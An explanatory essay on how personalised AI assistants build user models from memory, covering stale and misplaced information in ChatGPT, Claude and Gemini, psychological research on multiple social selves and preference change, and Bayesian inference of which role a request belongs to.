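# Which self should personalised AI model? Past behaviour, present preferences and multiple social identities

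## What is a user model, and how can it go wrong?

Personalised AI systems adapt their behaviour to the person using them. For example, a music service might queue more jazz for a jazz listener, and a chatbot might skip the beginner's explanation for a working programmer. To do this, a system needs a user model, which is whatever it stores or infers about a person and uses to adapt to them. In chatbots built on large language models (programs that generate text from the text they receive), much of the user model is memory, the information about the user that the assistant keeps between conversations. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), written before ChatGPT or its rivals had such a feature, distinguishes three kinds of personalisation: to a user's values, to narrower preferences about style such as length and formality, and to knowledge about the user. Chatbot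 memory consists mostly of this third kind, knowledge about the user, which can go wrong in more than one way.

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and part-time city-council member in a small Utah town, ran into two of these problems. The Wall Street Journal told his story in an article that the Hindustan Times also ran, as *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. Del Rosario used chatbots for meal plans and scheduling, and had mentioned a spouse and three children. When he and his wife separated, he had to tell the chatbot so that it would leave her out of a future trip. It then kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he vented about a bad day at work, it attributed his stress to the divorce. He objected that he hadn't wanted it to "opine about my divorce at every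 chance".

Before Del Rosario mentioned his separation, the chatbot treated his marriage as intact. It was using stale information, which was once true of the user but no longer is. After he mentioned the separation, the chatbot's record was correct, but its replies got worse because it brought up his recent divorce in an answer about his calendar. The divorce was misplaced information, which is true of the user but does not belong in the present context. Context here means the audience, purpose and part of life to which a request belongs.

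The two faults are easy to confuse because both feel like talking to someone who isn't paying attention. But the obvious cure for staleness is to tell the system more, and Del Rosario made the second fault possible by doing that. The same article has clearer examples of each. A runner mentions that she is training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never reports the injury. She keeps getting meal plans for a highly active person only because the system's information is out of date. Del Rosario, by contrast, had mentioned that he was trying to lose weight, and the chatbot brought this up when he wanted restaurants on an out-of-town trip. He still had that goal but wasn't planning to diet on holiday.

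A memory can also be wrong from the start. A parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms, and weeks later gets productivity advice for attention problems that the parent doesn't have. The memory was never true in any context, because the system recorded a question about the child as a fact about the parent.

### From conversation to prompt

A language model on its own retains nothing from one chat to the next. Anything it appears to recall must be in its prompt, the text it receives before it generates an answer. Memory therefore depends on separate software that extracts facts from conversations, stores them, and later adds some or all of them to a prompt.

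Extraction can happen during a conversation or afterwards. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its 2026 memory system, says the 2024 version wrote memories only while the user was chatting and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It missed most of what people mention in passing, and the memories it did save tended to go stale. The newer method runs in the background and builds a picture of the user from many past conversations without being asked, which captures more but requires more guessing. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, Gaertner (2026) objects that the result records a system's interpretation of people's remarks more than the remarks themselves. That's right, though a system that kept raw transcripts would still have to interpret them when the user asked the next question.

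Both of Del Rosario's faults can start with how a memory is stored. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the 2024 launch announcement, OpenAI told users that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", which meant that deleting a chat would not delete the memory taken from it. If a user types "work is killing me this month, I can't sleep", the system might store only "user has trouble sleeping", leaving out the month and the job. If an entry has lost its date, a system has little reason to treat it as old, and if it has lost its setting, a system has little reason to keep it to one part of the user's life.

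Then the system has to use what it stored. In the simplest form, the prompt is the whole memory set followed by the query. Call the memories $M = \{m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n\}$ and the query $q$. The model receives

$$P = (m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n, q)$$

and generates its answer from all of $P$. Every memory therefore has a chance to affect every answer. A request for a cake recipe arrives with the divorce attached, and the model has to disregard it.

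The alternative is retrieval, in which a selection step $R$ picks a few memories for the query, so that the prompt becomes $(R(M, q), q)$. Commonly, the software converts the query and each memory into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then selects the memories closest to the query. This keeps a memory of the user's divorce out of the prompt when they ask for a cake recipe. It helps much less when they mention a bad day at work, because a complaint about stress is close in meaning to a stored line about a stressful divorce. Similarity also doesn't show whether a memory is out of date. "Training for a marathon" closely matches a question about exercise, even if the user has since injured a knee. Retrieval introduces a new problem too, because it can leave out something that matters, such as a nut allergy when the question is about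 a birthday cake.

Del Rosario could see the personalisation because the replies mentioned the divorce. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is more worried about influence that nobody can see. In an example from the Hindustan Times article, a user mentions money worries in passing and asks for career advice weeks later, and the AI steers them towards better-paid jobs over ones that might suit them better. The answer doesn't mention the money worries, so the user sees nothing to object to.

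### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

The main products mix these methods. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions written by the user, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version keeps a list of separate items, while the current one continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. Even a loosely related detail can count as relevant. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said that they like Thai food, which may shape the answer when they next ask what to have for lunch.

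OpenAI built ChatGPT's current memory system partly to keep memories from going out of date. When a trip ends, the software rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so that a later request for takeaway food doesn't bring up restaurants in Singapore. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives results from OpenAI's own tests. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the 2026 one, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These are large gains, but the new system still gets about a quarter of the time-dependent cases wrong. The Singapore trip is also an easy case because it has a known end date, whereas a calendar can't show when a marriage or a taste for steak has ended.

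Anthropic has moved Claude from near the simple form to a more selective one. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes both versions. The older one, which a small number of organisations still use, condenses a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours and supplies it as context for every new conversation outside a project. The current one saves individual topics while the user is still chatting, so a moved deadline carries over to the next conversation. A separate search function retrieves passages from old chats on request. Projects, which are workspaces for a particular piece of work, each have a separate memory. Other projects cannot draw on it, but by default its contents can still reach ordinary chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* confirms that Claude also leaves health, religion, politics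 and similar subjects out of memory unless the user opts in. That default prevents some of the most embarrassing misplacements, but it means people have to explain a medical condition again each time it is relevant.

Google's Gemini also builds a profile from past chats. In an example from Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, a user who mentions being lactose intolerant should stop getting milk-based suggestions. Gemini can show the user a summary of this profile, and WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) lists its headings: personal data and relationships, professional background and projects, travel and devices, media and entertainment, fitness and lifestyle. These headings sort facts by subject, but they don't record who the user was dealing with when a fact came up or what the fact was for. One would need to know both to judge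 where the fact belongs.

With the user's permission, Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search through a feature called Personal Intelligence. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches for material relevant to the request and adds it to the model's context. To suggest restaurants near a hotel on a coming trip, it might look up the booking and flight in recent emails, then past restaurant reservations as a guide to taste. With more sources, old facts can persist in more places. Google warns on a help page that when a user deletes or updates something in a connected app, Gemini may not reflect the change until days later. Google's *Make the switch* also invites people to have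 another assistant summarise them and then to paste the summary into Gemini, which presumably copies over that assistant's mistakes.

Venkatachary openly lists known faults, which cover both of Del Rosario's complaints. Gemini may miss a divorce and propose an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It is also prone to what Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Another user, who has a marathon coming up, asks which socks to buy and is shown only running socks.

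### What people say and what they do

A user model draws partly on stated preferences, which are what a person says they want. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes "Always give me vegetarian recipes" among its sample entries. The model also draws on revealed preferences, which are inferred from a person's choices, as recorded in receipts, bookings, photographs and viewing histories. The term "revealed preference" comes from economics, and the idea is appealing because acting on a preference usually takes more money or time than stating one.

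The weak point in a user model is the inference from what someone chose to what they want. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes a user with hundreds of photos from a golf course, whom Gemini might take for a keen golfer. The photos accurately show where he was, but he doesn't care for golf and is there because his son plays. Venkatachary adds a user who bought heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother, and another who bought the first book in a series and returned it the next day. What someone chooses depends on what they want, but also on who they are choosing for, what was on offer, what it cost and what they expected it to be like, so quite different people can leave the same record of choices.

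So a record of behaviour is evidence about a person, not a description of them. An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that the first makes it more probable. Hundreds of photos at a golf course are roughly as probable for a devoted father whose son plays as for a golfer, so they barely help to tell the two apart. Another hundred would add little, because they would have the same cause as the first. A single receipt for a round the man played alone would help more. The form of a stored memory matters for the same reason. If the system later learns that his son plays, "often photographed at a golf course" will still be accurate, but "loves golf" will no longer be justified, and a system that kept only the second note will have discarded the evidence it needs to correct it.

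Systems also have to interpret what people tell them. Del Rosario meant it when he said that he was trying to lose weight, and he left the exception for holidays unspoken because people generally do. One of Venkatachary's examples is a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" and a week later gets another steakhouse recommendation. That is a plain failure, but "usually" leaves room for steak on some occasions, and the user didn't say which. Kirk and colleagues point out that aligning a model with someone's instructions, intentions, revealed or ideal preferences, or values are subtly different aims. A system can do well on one and miss another.

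### Maya

Maya is an invented user, and so is everything about her. She has a job at a hospital, a family, and a sideline in amateur stand-up comedy, and she uses one assistant account for all of it. Suppose that its memory holds four lines about her:

- works at a hospital
- plans meals and outings for her family
- performs amateur stand-up comedy
- likes steakhouses

Lately she has begun choosing vegetarian restaurants. She hasn't told the assistant why.

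In the simple form, all four lines go in front of every request she makes. When she wants help with an email to colleagues about a rota change, the line about comedy is true and current but irrelevant, and an email full of jokes would be a case of misplaced information. But keeping the parts of her life completely separate would also be a mistake. If she is writing a comedy routine about night shifts, the assistant needs the line about the hospital, though her patients' stories should probably stay out of the routine.

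The steakhouse line may or may not be stale. Maya may have given up meat, or she may be trying to go without it for a month. Her daughter may have stopped eating meat, so the family now picks restaurants to suit her, or the other comedians may like a cheap vegetarian place near the club. These explanations would all produce similar bookings but call for different advice. A steakhouse is still a fine suggestion for lunch with someone from the hospital if the daughter is the reason, but a bad one in any company if Maya has given up meat. An assistant that replaces "likes steakhouses" with "is vegetarian" has picked one explanation on evidence that fits them all. A more careful assistant would record that she has been choosing vegetarian restaurants, since when and with whom, and that the reason is unknown.

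## Does a person have one self or several, and how much do they change?

Maya's assistant has stored facts about her as a hospital worker, as a mother who plans the family's meals and as a comedian. She behaves differently in each role and may want different things in each. Psychologists have long argued over whether that makes someone one self or several. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James defined a person's social self as the recognition he gets from other people. He thought a man has as many social selves as there are people who carry an image of him in their minds. But those people fall into groups, so in practice he has one for each group whose opinion he cares about. James's examples include a youth who is demure in front of his parents and teachers but "swears and swaggers like a pirate" among his friends.

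James thought this could be either a "discordant splitting", as when someone is afraid to let one set of acquaintances know what he is like elsewhere, or a harmonious division of labour, as when a man is tender to his children and stern to the soldiers under his command.

The sociologist Erving Goffman took the idea further in his 1959 book *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*. He compared people to actors who perform for different audiences. Their self-presentation is the version of themselves they show to a given audience. They maintain it through what Goffman called audience segregation, which means keeping the people who see them in one role from seeing them in another. Audiences usually cooperate because it saves them time and emotional energy. A diner can deal with a waitress only in her role as a waitress, and city life would be exhausting if customers had to hear about the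 seller's troubles every time they bought something.

Showing different sides to different people need not be deceitful, though some of Goffman's performers are frauds, such as the bookmaker who runs his business behind a cigar shop. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, and Maya isn't doing that when she leaves comedy out of an email about the rota. Her colleagues know that she has a life outside the hospital, and they aren't relying on the email to tell them about it. She would be deceiving them if she said she was ill and went to perform at a club. James's officer isn't faking with his children or with his soldiers either, since the two groups need different things from him.

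### When the audiences meet

People can't keep their audiences separate when they have to address everyone at once. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, describe how social media combine many audiences into one, which they call context collapse. They draw on Joshua Meyrowitz's 1985 book *No Sense of Place*, which argued that radio and television had removed the barriers between social situations. His example was the Black Power advocate Stokely Carmichael, who spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. On television he had to choose one, and he chose the style he used with black audiences, which engaged them but alienated white viewers.

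Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and received 226 responses from 181 people. They found some respondents through their own followers and didn't try to get a representative sample, so we can't use the study to estimate how common each habit is. But it does show what people do when they can't keep their audiences apart. Many wrote for the most sensitive reader they could imagine, often a parent, partner or boss, and left out anything that might upset that person. One user avoided family problems and "relationship rants" on Twitter but thought they belonged on Facebook.

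A few respondents objected to the idea of having an audience. One would rather lose followers than compromise the "wholeness" of what they posted. Marwick and boyd doubt that anyone can speak without some audience in mind. They ask whether we are more authentic with our book club or with our gym partner, a question that seems hard to settle.

An assistant with one memory for everything can cause a similar collapse, but the user gets less warning. People on Twitter knew that their boss might be reading. Someone complaining to a chatbot has no reason to think about the colleagues they will email the next day, even though the complaint may affect how the assistant drafts that email.

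### How much one person varies

James and Goffman argued mostly from examples. The personality psychologist William Fleeson measured the variation in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004). He used experience sampling, which means asking people about their behaviour repeatedly in daily life. Participants might carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate how they were acting at that moment from 1 to 7 on five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect.

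The typical participant's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied between participants. It was about as changeable as their emotions, which most people think of as passing. The review article *How Stable, Really?* summarises a later analysis of several such studies, in which Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher concluded that the typical individual "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". So a person everyone calls an introvert will spend some of the week acting like an extravert.

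Perhaps people all adapt in the same way, so that everyone talks less in a seminar than at a party but the most talkative guest is still the most talkative student. That turns out to be true only to a small degree. Fleeson cites a 1968 review by Walter Mischel, who found that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, a correlation $r$ gives the chance that two people keep the same order on both occasions:

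$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For correlations of 0.3 and 0.4, this comes to about 60% and 63%. So if Ann is more talkative than Ben at the party, a bet that she will also be more talkative in the seminar is only a little better than a coin toss.

Yet when Fleeson averaged each person's behaviour over a week and compared it with their average for another week, the correlation was about 0.9. With that figure, the chance of Ann and Ben keeping their order rises to about 86%. The two findings are compatible because averaging cancels out much of the variation between occasions. If single occasions correlate at $r$, and each occasion is a fair sample of the person's behaviour, the correlation between two averages of $n$ occasions is

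$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $n = 20$, this gives 0.9. Averaging twenty weakly informative observations of someone gives a reliable result, but it doesn't make the twenty-first occasion much easier to predict.

These results count against the strongest reading of Goffman, in which the self is only a "product of the scene that comes off" and nothing lasts from one scene to the next. Psychologists have also tested, under controlled conditions, whether people's averages are stable only because they keep going back to the same scenes. In that study, 97 people each attended 20 hour-long laboratory sessions while observers rated their behaviour. Most of the variation was again within each person, yet people's overall patterns remained consistent, with correlations of around 0.8. The situations couldn't account for that consistency, so the people must have contributed something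 of their own.

A user model that averages a person's behaviour can describe behaviour that never happens. Suppose Maya's work emails all rate 2 for playfulness and her comedy scripts all rate 6. Her average is 4, and an assistant that aimed for 4 would write emails that are too playful and scripts that aren't playful enough.

### Do people want different things in different roles?

Fleeson measured how people act, and people can act differently without wanting different things. Several experiments have studied wants more directly by reminding people of one of their social identities before asking them to choose. A social identity is a person's sense of who they are in a role or as a member of a group, such as nurse, parent or Muslim.

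In *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, Shafir (2003) describes an experiment he ran with Robyn LeBoeuf on undergraduates, who are expected to be scholars but also spend much of their time socialising. Half of them answered a short survey on topics such as mixed bathrooms in student housing, which was meant to bring their social lives to mind. The other half answered questions about political issues, which were meant to bring out their scholarly side. All the students then made hypothetical choices between a serious option and a lighter one, such as *The Economist* or *Cosmopolitan*. Those who had answered the political questions chose the serious option significantly more often.

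In another experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir studied cultural frame switching, in which people who belong to two cultures think or choose differently depending on which culture is on their minds. The participants came from China, Taiwan and other East Asian countries and had lived in the United States for 15.7 years on average. A random half received everything in Chinese and answered questions such as which Chinese landmark they would like to visit. The rest received everything in English and answered similar questions about America. In four scenarios, all participants then considered whether to choose an unusual car colour, try a new dish instead of the usual one, return a favour, and cooperate in a game where each player gains by betraying the other. LeBoeuf and Shafir scored the answers from 0 for the stereotypically Chinese option to 1 for the American one. The English group scored higher,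 and a difference that large would arise less than 0.3% of the time if the materials had no effect.

That figure shows that the difference was probably real, but not how big it was. It's also unclear what changed. Someone filling in a form in Chinese may imagine a Chinese reader and give answers that reader would approve of. In that case the experiment measured how participants presented themselves, and their preference in cars may not have changed.

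LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010), in *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, also found that participants were less satisfied with a choice when the identity on their minds as they judged or used what they had chosen differed from the one on their minds when they chose it. For example, Maya might book Saturday's family dinner during a shift, with her colleagues' tastes in mind, and regret it when she sits down with her children. The paper's effects appeared only in people who held the relevant identity and identified with it, so a reminder of parenthood should have little effect on a parent who doesn't think of themselves mainly as a parent.

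All of these experiments warrant caution, because using a short survey to evoke an identity is a form of priming, and some of the best-known results on identity priming have failed to replicate. Shafir opens his discussion with one of them, a 1999 study in which Margaret Shih, Todd Pittinsky and Nalini Ambady reported that Asian-American women did better on a maths test after a survey that evoked their ethnicity than after one that evoked their gender. In 2014 Gibson, Losee and Vitiello repeated the experiment and found the effect only after removing participants who didn't know the stereotypes about Asians, women and maths. Moon and Roeder also repeated it that year and didn't find the effect.

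Researchers have also disagreed about whether reminding bankers of their profession makes them more dishonest. In a 2014 study, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked employees of a large bank to toss coins in private and report the results, with money at stake. Employees they had first reminded of their profession claimed to have won about 58% of the tosses, against about 52% for the others. In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported that the same kind of reminder hadn't made bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific more dishonest.

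These failures don't refute LeBoeuf's experiments, which concern other choices, but they are a good reason not to rely much on what people choose a few minutes after a survey. Roles may still matter, because a question about student bathrooms is a much weaker cue than a hospital ward full of colleagues. Fleeson's studies are better evidence that behaviour depends on the situation, because they followed people through their daily lives.

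### How much people change over the years

Some of this variation will look like change to an assistant that sees a person on only a few occasions. A preference change is a lasting change in what a person wants or values, not a passing mood or exception. The best long-term evidence is about personality. Psychologists measure its stability by whether people keep their positions relative to each other (rank-order stability) and whether the group's average stays the same (mean-level stability).

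In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 longitudinal studies, which test the same people more than once. Over a gap of about seven years, the correlation between earlier and later trait scores was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at around 30, and 0.74 between 50 and 70. By the formula above, two students keep the same order on a trait about two times in three, and two people in their fifties about three times in four. In 2006 Roberts, Kate Walton and Wolfgang Viechtbauer looked at group averages in 92 longitudinal studies. People tended to become more conscientious and emotionally stable as they aged, especially between 20 and 40.

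Values also seem fairly durable, at least over short periods. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and reported in 2016 that people largely kept their positions relative to one another on broad values such as openness to change. However, an assistant might keep memories for much longer than three years.

People can change in ways these figures don't show. If everyone in a group becomes more conscientious by the same amount, the rank order stays the same even though every person has changed. If half of a group becomes more religious and the other half less, the average may not move. Neither measure tracks particular choices. Maya could have the same personality scores as five years ago, and rank caring for others just as highly, but have stopped eating meat. She might even have stopped because of that value, after learning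 something new about farming. An assistant usually has to get a single choice right, whereas traits and values are stable partly because they summarise many choices.

### Do people expect to change?

*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, suggests that people underestimate how much they will change, which would make it hard for them to warn their AI assistants. The three psychologists surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers then compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds reported, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years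 younger expected.

In one part of the research, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago.

One possible explanation is that memory exaggerates past change. To check, Quoidbach and his colleagues turned to an American survey that had tested the same people's personalities about ten years apart, and the change it had measured was closer to what their own participants remembered than to what they predicted. But there is a statistical problem that this check doesn't remove. Suppose someone rates 4 on a trait today and is equally likely to rate 3 or 5 in ten years. Their best guess is 4, so they predict no change, although they are certain to change by one point. In general, if $x$ is the present score and $Y$ the future one,

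$$|\mathbb{E}[Y]-x| \le \mathbb{E}|Y-x|$$

The change implied by a person's best guess about their future can be smaller than the change they should expect to undergo. Even people who understood their own futures perfectly could therefore predict less change than actually occurs. For example, if everyone has a 60% chance of keeping their favourite hobby, everyone should guess that they will keep it, and about 40% will be wrong. Errors in personality tests also inflate the measured change, because they make two scores from the same person differ even when the person hasn't changed.

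The concert prices avoid this problem but have others. A band that someone loved ten years ago may no longer be as good, and people may expect all tickets to cost more in ten years. So the study is weaker evidence of an illusion than its title suggests. This weakness matters little for an assistant, however. If the best guess about next year's tastes is this year's tastes, users will sincerely describe their preferences as settled, and many of them will be wrong.

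### A true self, or preferences made on the spot?

James gave some support to the common view that a true self lies beneath a person's roles and moods, which express or hide it. Besides the social selves, he described a "spiritual self" made up of a person's inner faculties and dispositions, and he thought everyone feels a centre within it that welcomes some things and rejects others. But when he tried to observe this centre in his own mind, he could clearly make out only bodily movements, mostly in the head and throat, though he added that other people might find something different. Even if someone feels like one person, that feeling does not specify what they want.

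More recently, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) asked participants how much someone's identity would change if their memories, moral beliefs or preferences changed. Changes to memories and to widely shared moral beliefs, such as beliefs about murder, seemed to matter more than changes to preferences or to controversial moral beliefs. On this view Maya would still be Maya if she lost her taste for steak, and perhaps even if she gave it up on principle, since the ethics of eating meat is controversial. That's a reason not to treat someone as a new person whenever their tastes change. But people could make these judgements whether or not an inner core exists.

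There is also evidence that people see their own values in other people's true selves. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described a man who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on the attraction was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction was part of his true self. If people can't identify someone's true self without relying on their own values, a company that designs an assistant to serve the "real" user risks building in the company's values.

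Shafir defends nearly the opposite view, that people often construct their preferences while choosing instead of relying on ones they already have. In one of his experiments with Amos Tversky, students who had earned $1.50 could keep the money or swap it for a metal pen worth just over $2, and 25% kept the money. When they could also choose a pair of plastic pens, 53% kept it. Adding an option shouldn't make the money more attractive to someone who already prefers the metal pen, but it made the decision harder, and many students avoided deciding by keeping the money.

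In a more serious example, Shafir and his colleagues asked nurses at kidney dialysis centres to imagine that an elderly relative needed a transplant. Among nurses told to assume they were a suitable match, 44% were willing to donate a kidney. The researchers told a second group that their suitability was unknown and asked whether they would take a test. In that group, 69% agreed, and 93% of those who agreed were willing to donate on learning that they matched, or about 65% of the whole group. Both groups ended up facing the same decision with the same information. Shafir's explanation is that people take their earlier steps as evidence of what they want, so a nurse who has agreed to the test sees herself as someone who would donate.

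Some findings in this literature have not held up. Shafir also asked people to choose between a parent with striking strengths and weaknesses and a bland one. Most chose the striking parent both when asked who should get custody of a child and when asked who should be denied it. When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this and seven similar problems with about 1,000 people in 2021, they found no overall effect. There is much stronger evidence that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Richard Klein and colleagues confirmed this in 2014, when they tested 13 published findings in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. In the same project, they failed to replicate an experiment on priming Americans with their national flag.

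The results that have held up rule out the idea that people always have a complete ranking of their options, but they don't show that all preferences are made up on the spot. A pen and $1.50 are worth nearly the same to most students, so a small influence can change which one they choose. Rearranging a menu wouldn't get a devout Muslim to order pork. People seem to have some firm commitments and a general sense of what they like, and to work out much of the rest when they have to. The kidney example suggests that we can't tell which preferences are firm from the stakes alone, although those nurses were only imagining the decision.

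### Is there a fixed target to find?

If a person has one true self, a user model has a fixed target, and with enough data it could average out the variation between occasions as noise. Fleeson's weekly averages make this reasonable for general tendencies, such as how much detail someone usually likes in an answer. But if people want different things in different roles, the model has several targets, and more data from one role won't help much with another. A thousand of Maya's work emails would be little help in predicting what is funny at the club. The system would also need to infer which role a request belongs to, which is difficult.

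When Maya changes in lasting ways, the system's once accurate model of her can become out of date, and someone has to decide how much her earlier wishes still count.

If Maya constructs a preference as she chooses, there may be no preference for an assistant to model until someone asks her. Suppose she has never thought about whether she wants a quiet or a lively restaurant for her birthday. An assistant can't find the answer in her history because she hasn't formed one yet. If it shows her three quiet places and one lively one, the list may help produce the preference that the assistant then stores as a fact about her.

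## How can a system infer which side of a person applies?

Suppose Maya asks an assistant, "Write a short introduction of me for Thursday's event." The event might be a training day at the hospital, a fundraiser at her children's school or a comedy night, and each calls for a different introduction. People who practise what Goffman called audience segregation can usually see who is in front of them, but the assistant must infer the audience from only her request, its memories and perhaps a calendar.

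A statistician would treat the context as a hidden variable, which is something that affects what we observe but that we can't observe directly. Call it $z$, and let it be work, family or comedy. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each context after the request $q$:

$$P(z \mid q) \propto P(q \mid z)\,P(z)$$

The prior, $P(z)$, is the probability of the context before Maya writes anything, which the assistant might estimate from how often she uses it for each part of her life. The likelihood, $P(q \mid z)$, is the probability of such a request in that context. The symbol $\propto$ means that we still have to divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The assistant would then answer using only the memories that fit the context it has inferred.

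Suppose 60% of Maya's requests concern work, 30% her family and 10% comedy. Performers need introductions more often than hospital staff or parents do, so the likelihoods might be 0.2 for work, 0.1 for family and 0.7 for comedy.

| Context | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Family | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Comedy | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

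The actual probability of anyone typing that exact sentence is tiny in every context, but the inference depends only on the ratios between these probabilities. The request is 3.5 times as probable in comedy as at work, but Maya writes about work six times as often as about comedy, so work is still the more probable context.

This reasoning is correct, but it works badly for Maya's smaller roles. An assistant that always picked the most probable context would be right about 55% of such requests and wrong every time she was going on stage. She might then stop using it for comedy, which would lower the prior for comedy further.

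### When is it worth asking?

The assistant could also ask which event she means. Suppose a wrong guess costs Maya 10 units of annoyance and a question costs 1. If the assistant guesses work, it has about a 45% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is about 4.5 and asking is better. In general, if the best guess has probability $p$, a wrong guess costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, asking is better when

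$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

In Maya's case, the assistant should guess rather than ask her only if it is at least 90% sure. This threshold assumes that her answer would settle the matter and that all wrong guesses are equally bad.

The threshold depends heavily on what happens to the answer. If Maya reads the draft before anyone else, she can fix a mistake, so a wrong guess might mean a loss of only 2. The expected loss from guessing is then about 0.9, which makes guessing slightly better than asking. If the assistant emails the introduction straight to the organiser, a wrong guess might mean a loss of 50, and the assistant should ask unless it is 98% sure.

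Sometimes the assistant can find evidence without asking Maya. Suppose her calendar shows a booking at the comedy club on Thursday, and such a booking is 20 times as probable if her request is about comedy as if it isn't. The probability that her request is about comedy then rises from 0.32 to about 0.90, which just reaches the original threshold. The assistant could also write two introductions and let her choose, which takes her a little longer to read but saves her a reply.

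### Why more data may not settle it

An assistant would often get better at this with more of Maya's history. If each observation is 1.1 times as probable under one explanation as under another, fifty independent observations multiply the odds by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. But observations that fit both explanations equally well don't change the odds, however many there are. That is why hundreds of golf photos barely helped show whether the father in Google's example liked golf.

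Such observations are common because records of behaviour often leave out who else was there. A booking for four at a vegetarian restaurant looks the same whether Maya is taking her family or three people from the ward. The assistant could learn a lot from fifty such bookings about how often she eats out, but very little about which part of her life the meals belong to.

People also do things for other people, as that father does for his son. Woodward suggests that he can tell Gemini "I don't like golf", which should stop it from recommending clubs. But if Gemini stored only that sentence, it might also ignore the golf course when he asked where to have lunch on Saturday, even though he would be there. It would be more useful to tell Gemini that his son plays golf and he goes along.

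When people share an account, the system has to infer who is using the account as well as which role that person is in. Venkatachary warns that when a household shares an account for a service like YouTube, Gemini may attribute one member's interests to another. If someone on Maya's account watches an hour of cartoons, the viewer may be her daughter, or Maya looking for material. Gemini can also mistake a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend, so even when it infers that a present was for someone else, it may misidentify the recipient.

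In another of Venkatachary's examples, a user's inbox contains an email about his job, and Gemini may start tailoring its answers to a software engineer, whatever he asks about. In the formula, this is like setting the prior for work so high that hardly any request can outweigh it.

Phones could supply some of the missing information about the setting. *SensorPersona* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,580 hours of smartphone data from 20 people over up to three months. Its system converts sound, movement and location into text, looks up places within 100 metres, and uses a voice fingerprint to separate the user's speech from other people's. That could help show who else was at the golf course. However, the system looks for traits that hold across situations, such as "introverted and prefers staying at home on weekends", whereas Maya's assistant needs to know how she changes from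 one situation to another. Location can also mislead, since she might write her comedy introduction in the hospital canteen. And a microphone that is always on records the people around her, who may not have agreed to it.

### Several interests in one user

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping and social media sites, faced a simpler version of this problem before chatbots did. Many represented each user by a single embedding, like those assistants use to search memories, and recommended the items closest to it. But a point halfway between two unrelated interests may be close to neither, as with the average of Maya's emails and comedy scripts.

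*PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) describes how Pinterest, a site where people save images called pins, represented each user by several embeddings. The system groups a user's actions with Ward's method, which starts with every action in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. It then represents each group by its medoid, the pin with the smallest total distance to the others in the group. In tests that included experiments on live users, PinnerSage did significantly better than methods with a single embedding.

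Two other systems use neural networks to learn a user's separate interests. Researchers at Alibaba described MIND in 2019, and researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba described ComiRec in 2020. Both systems turn the user's past clicks into several vectors and use each one to retrieve a separate set of candidate items. ComiRec also has a setting that balances accuracy against variety when it merges the results.

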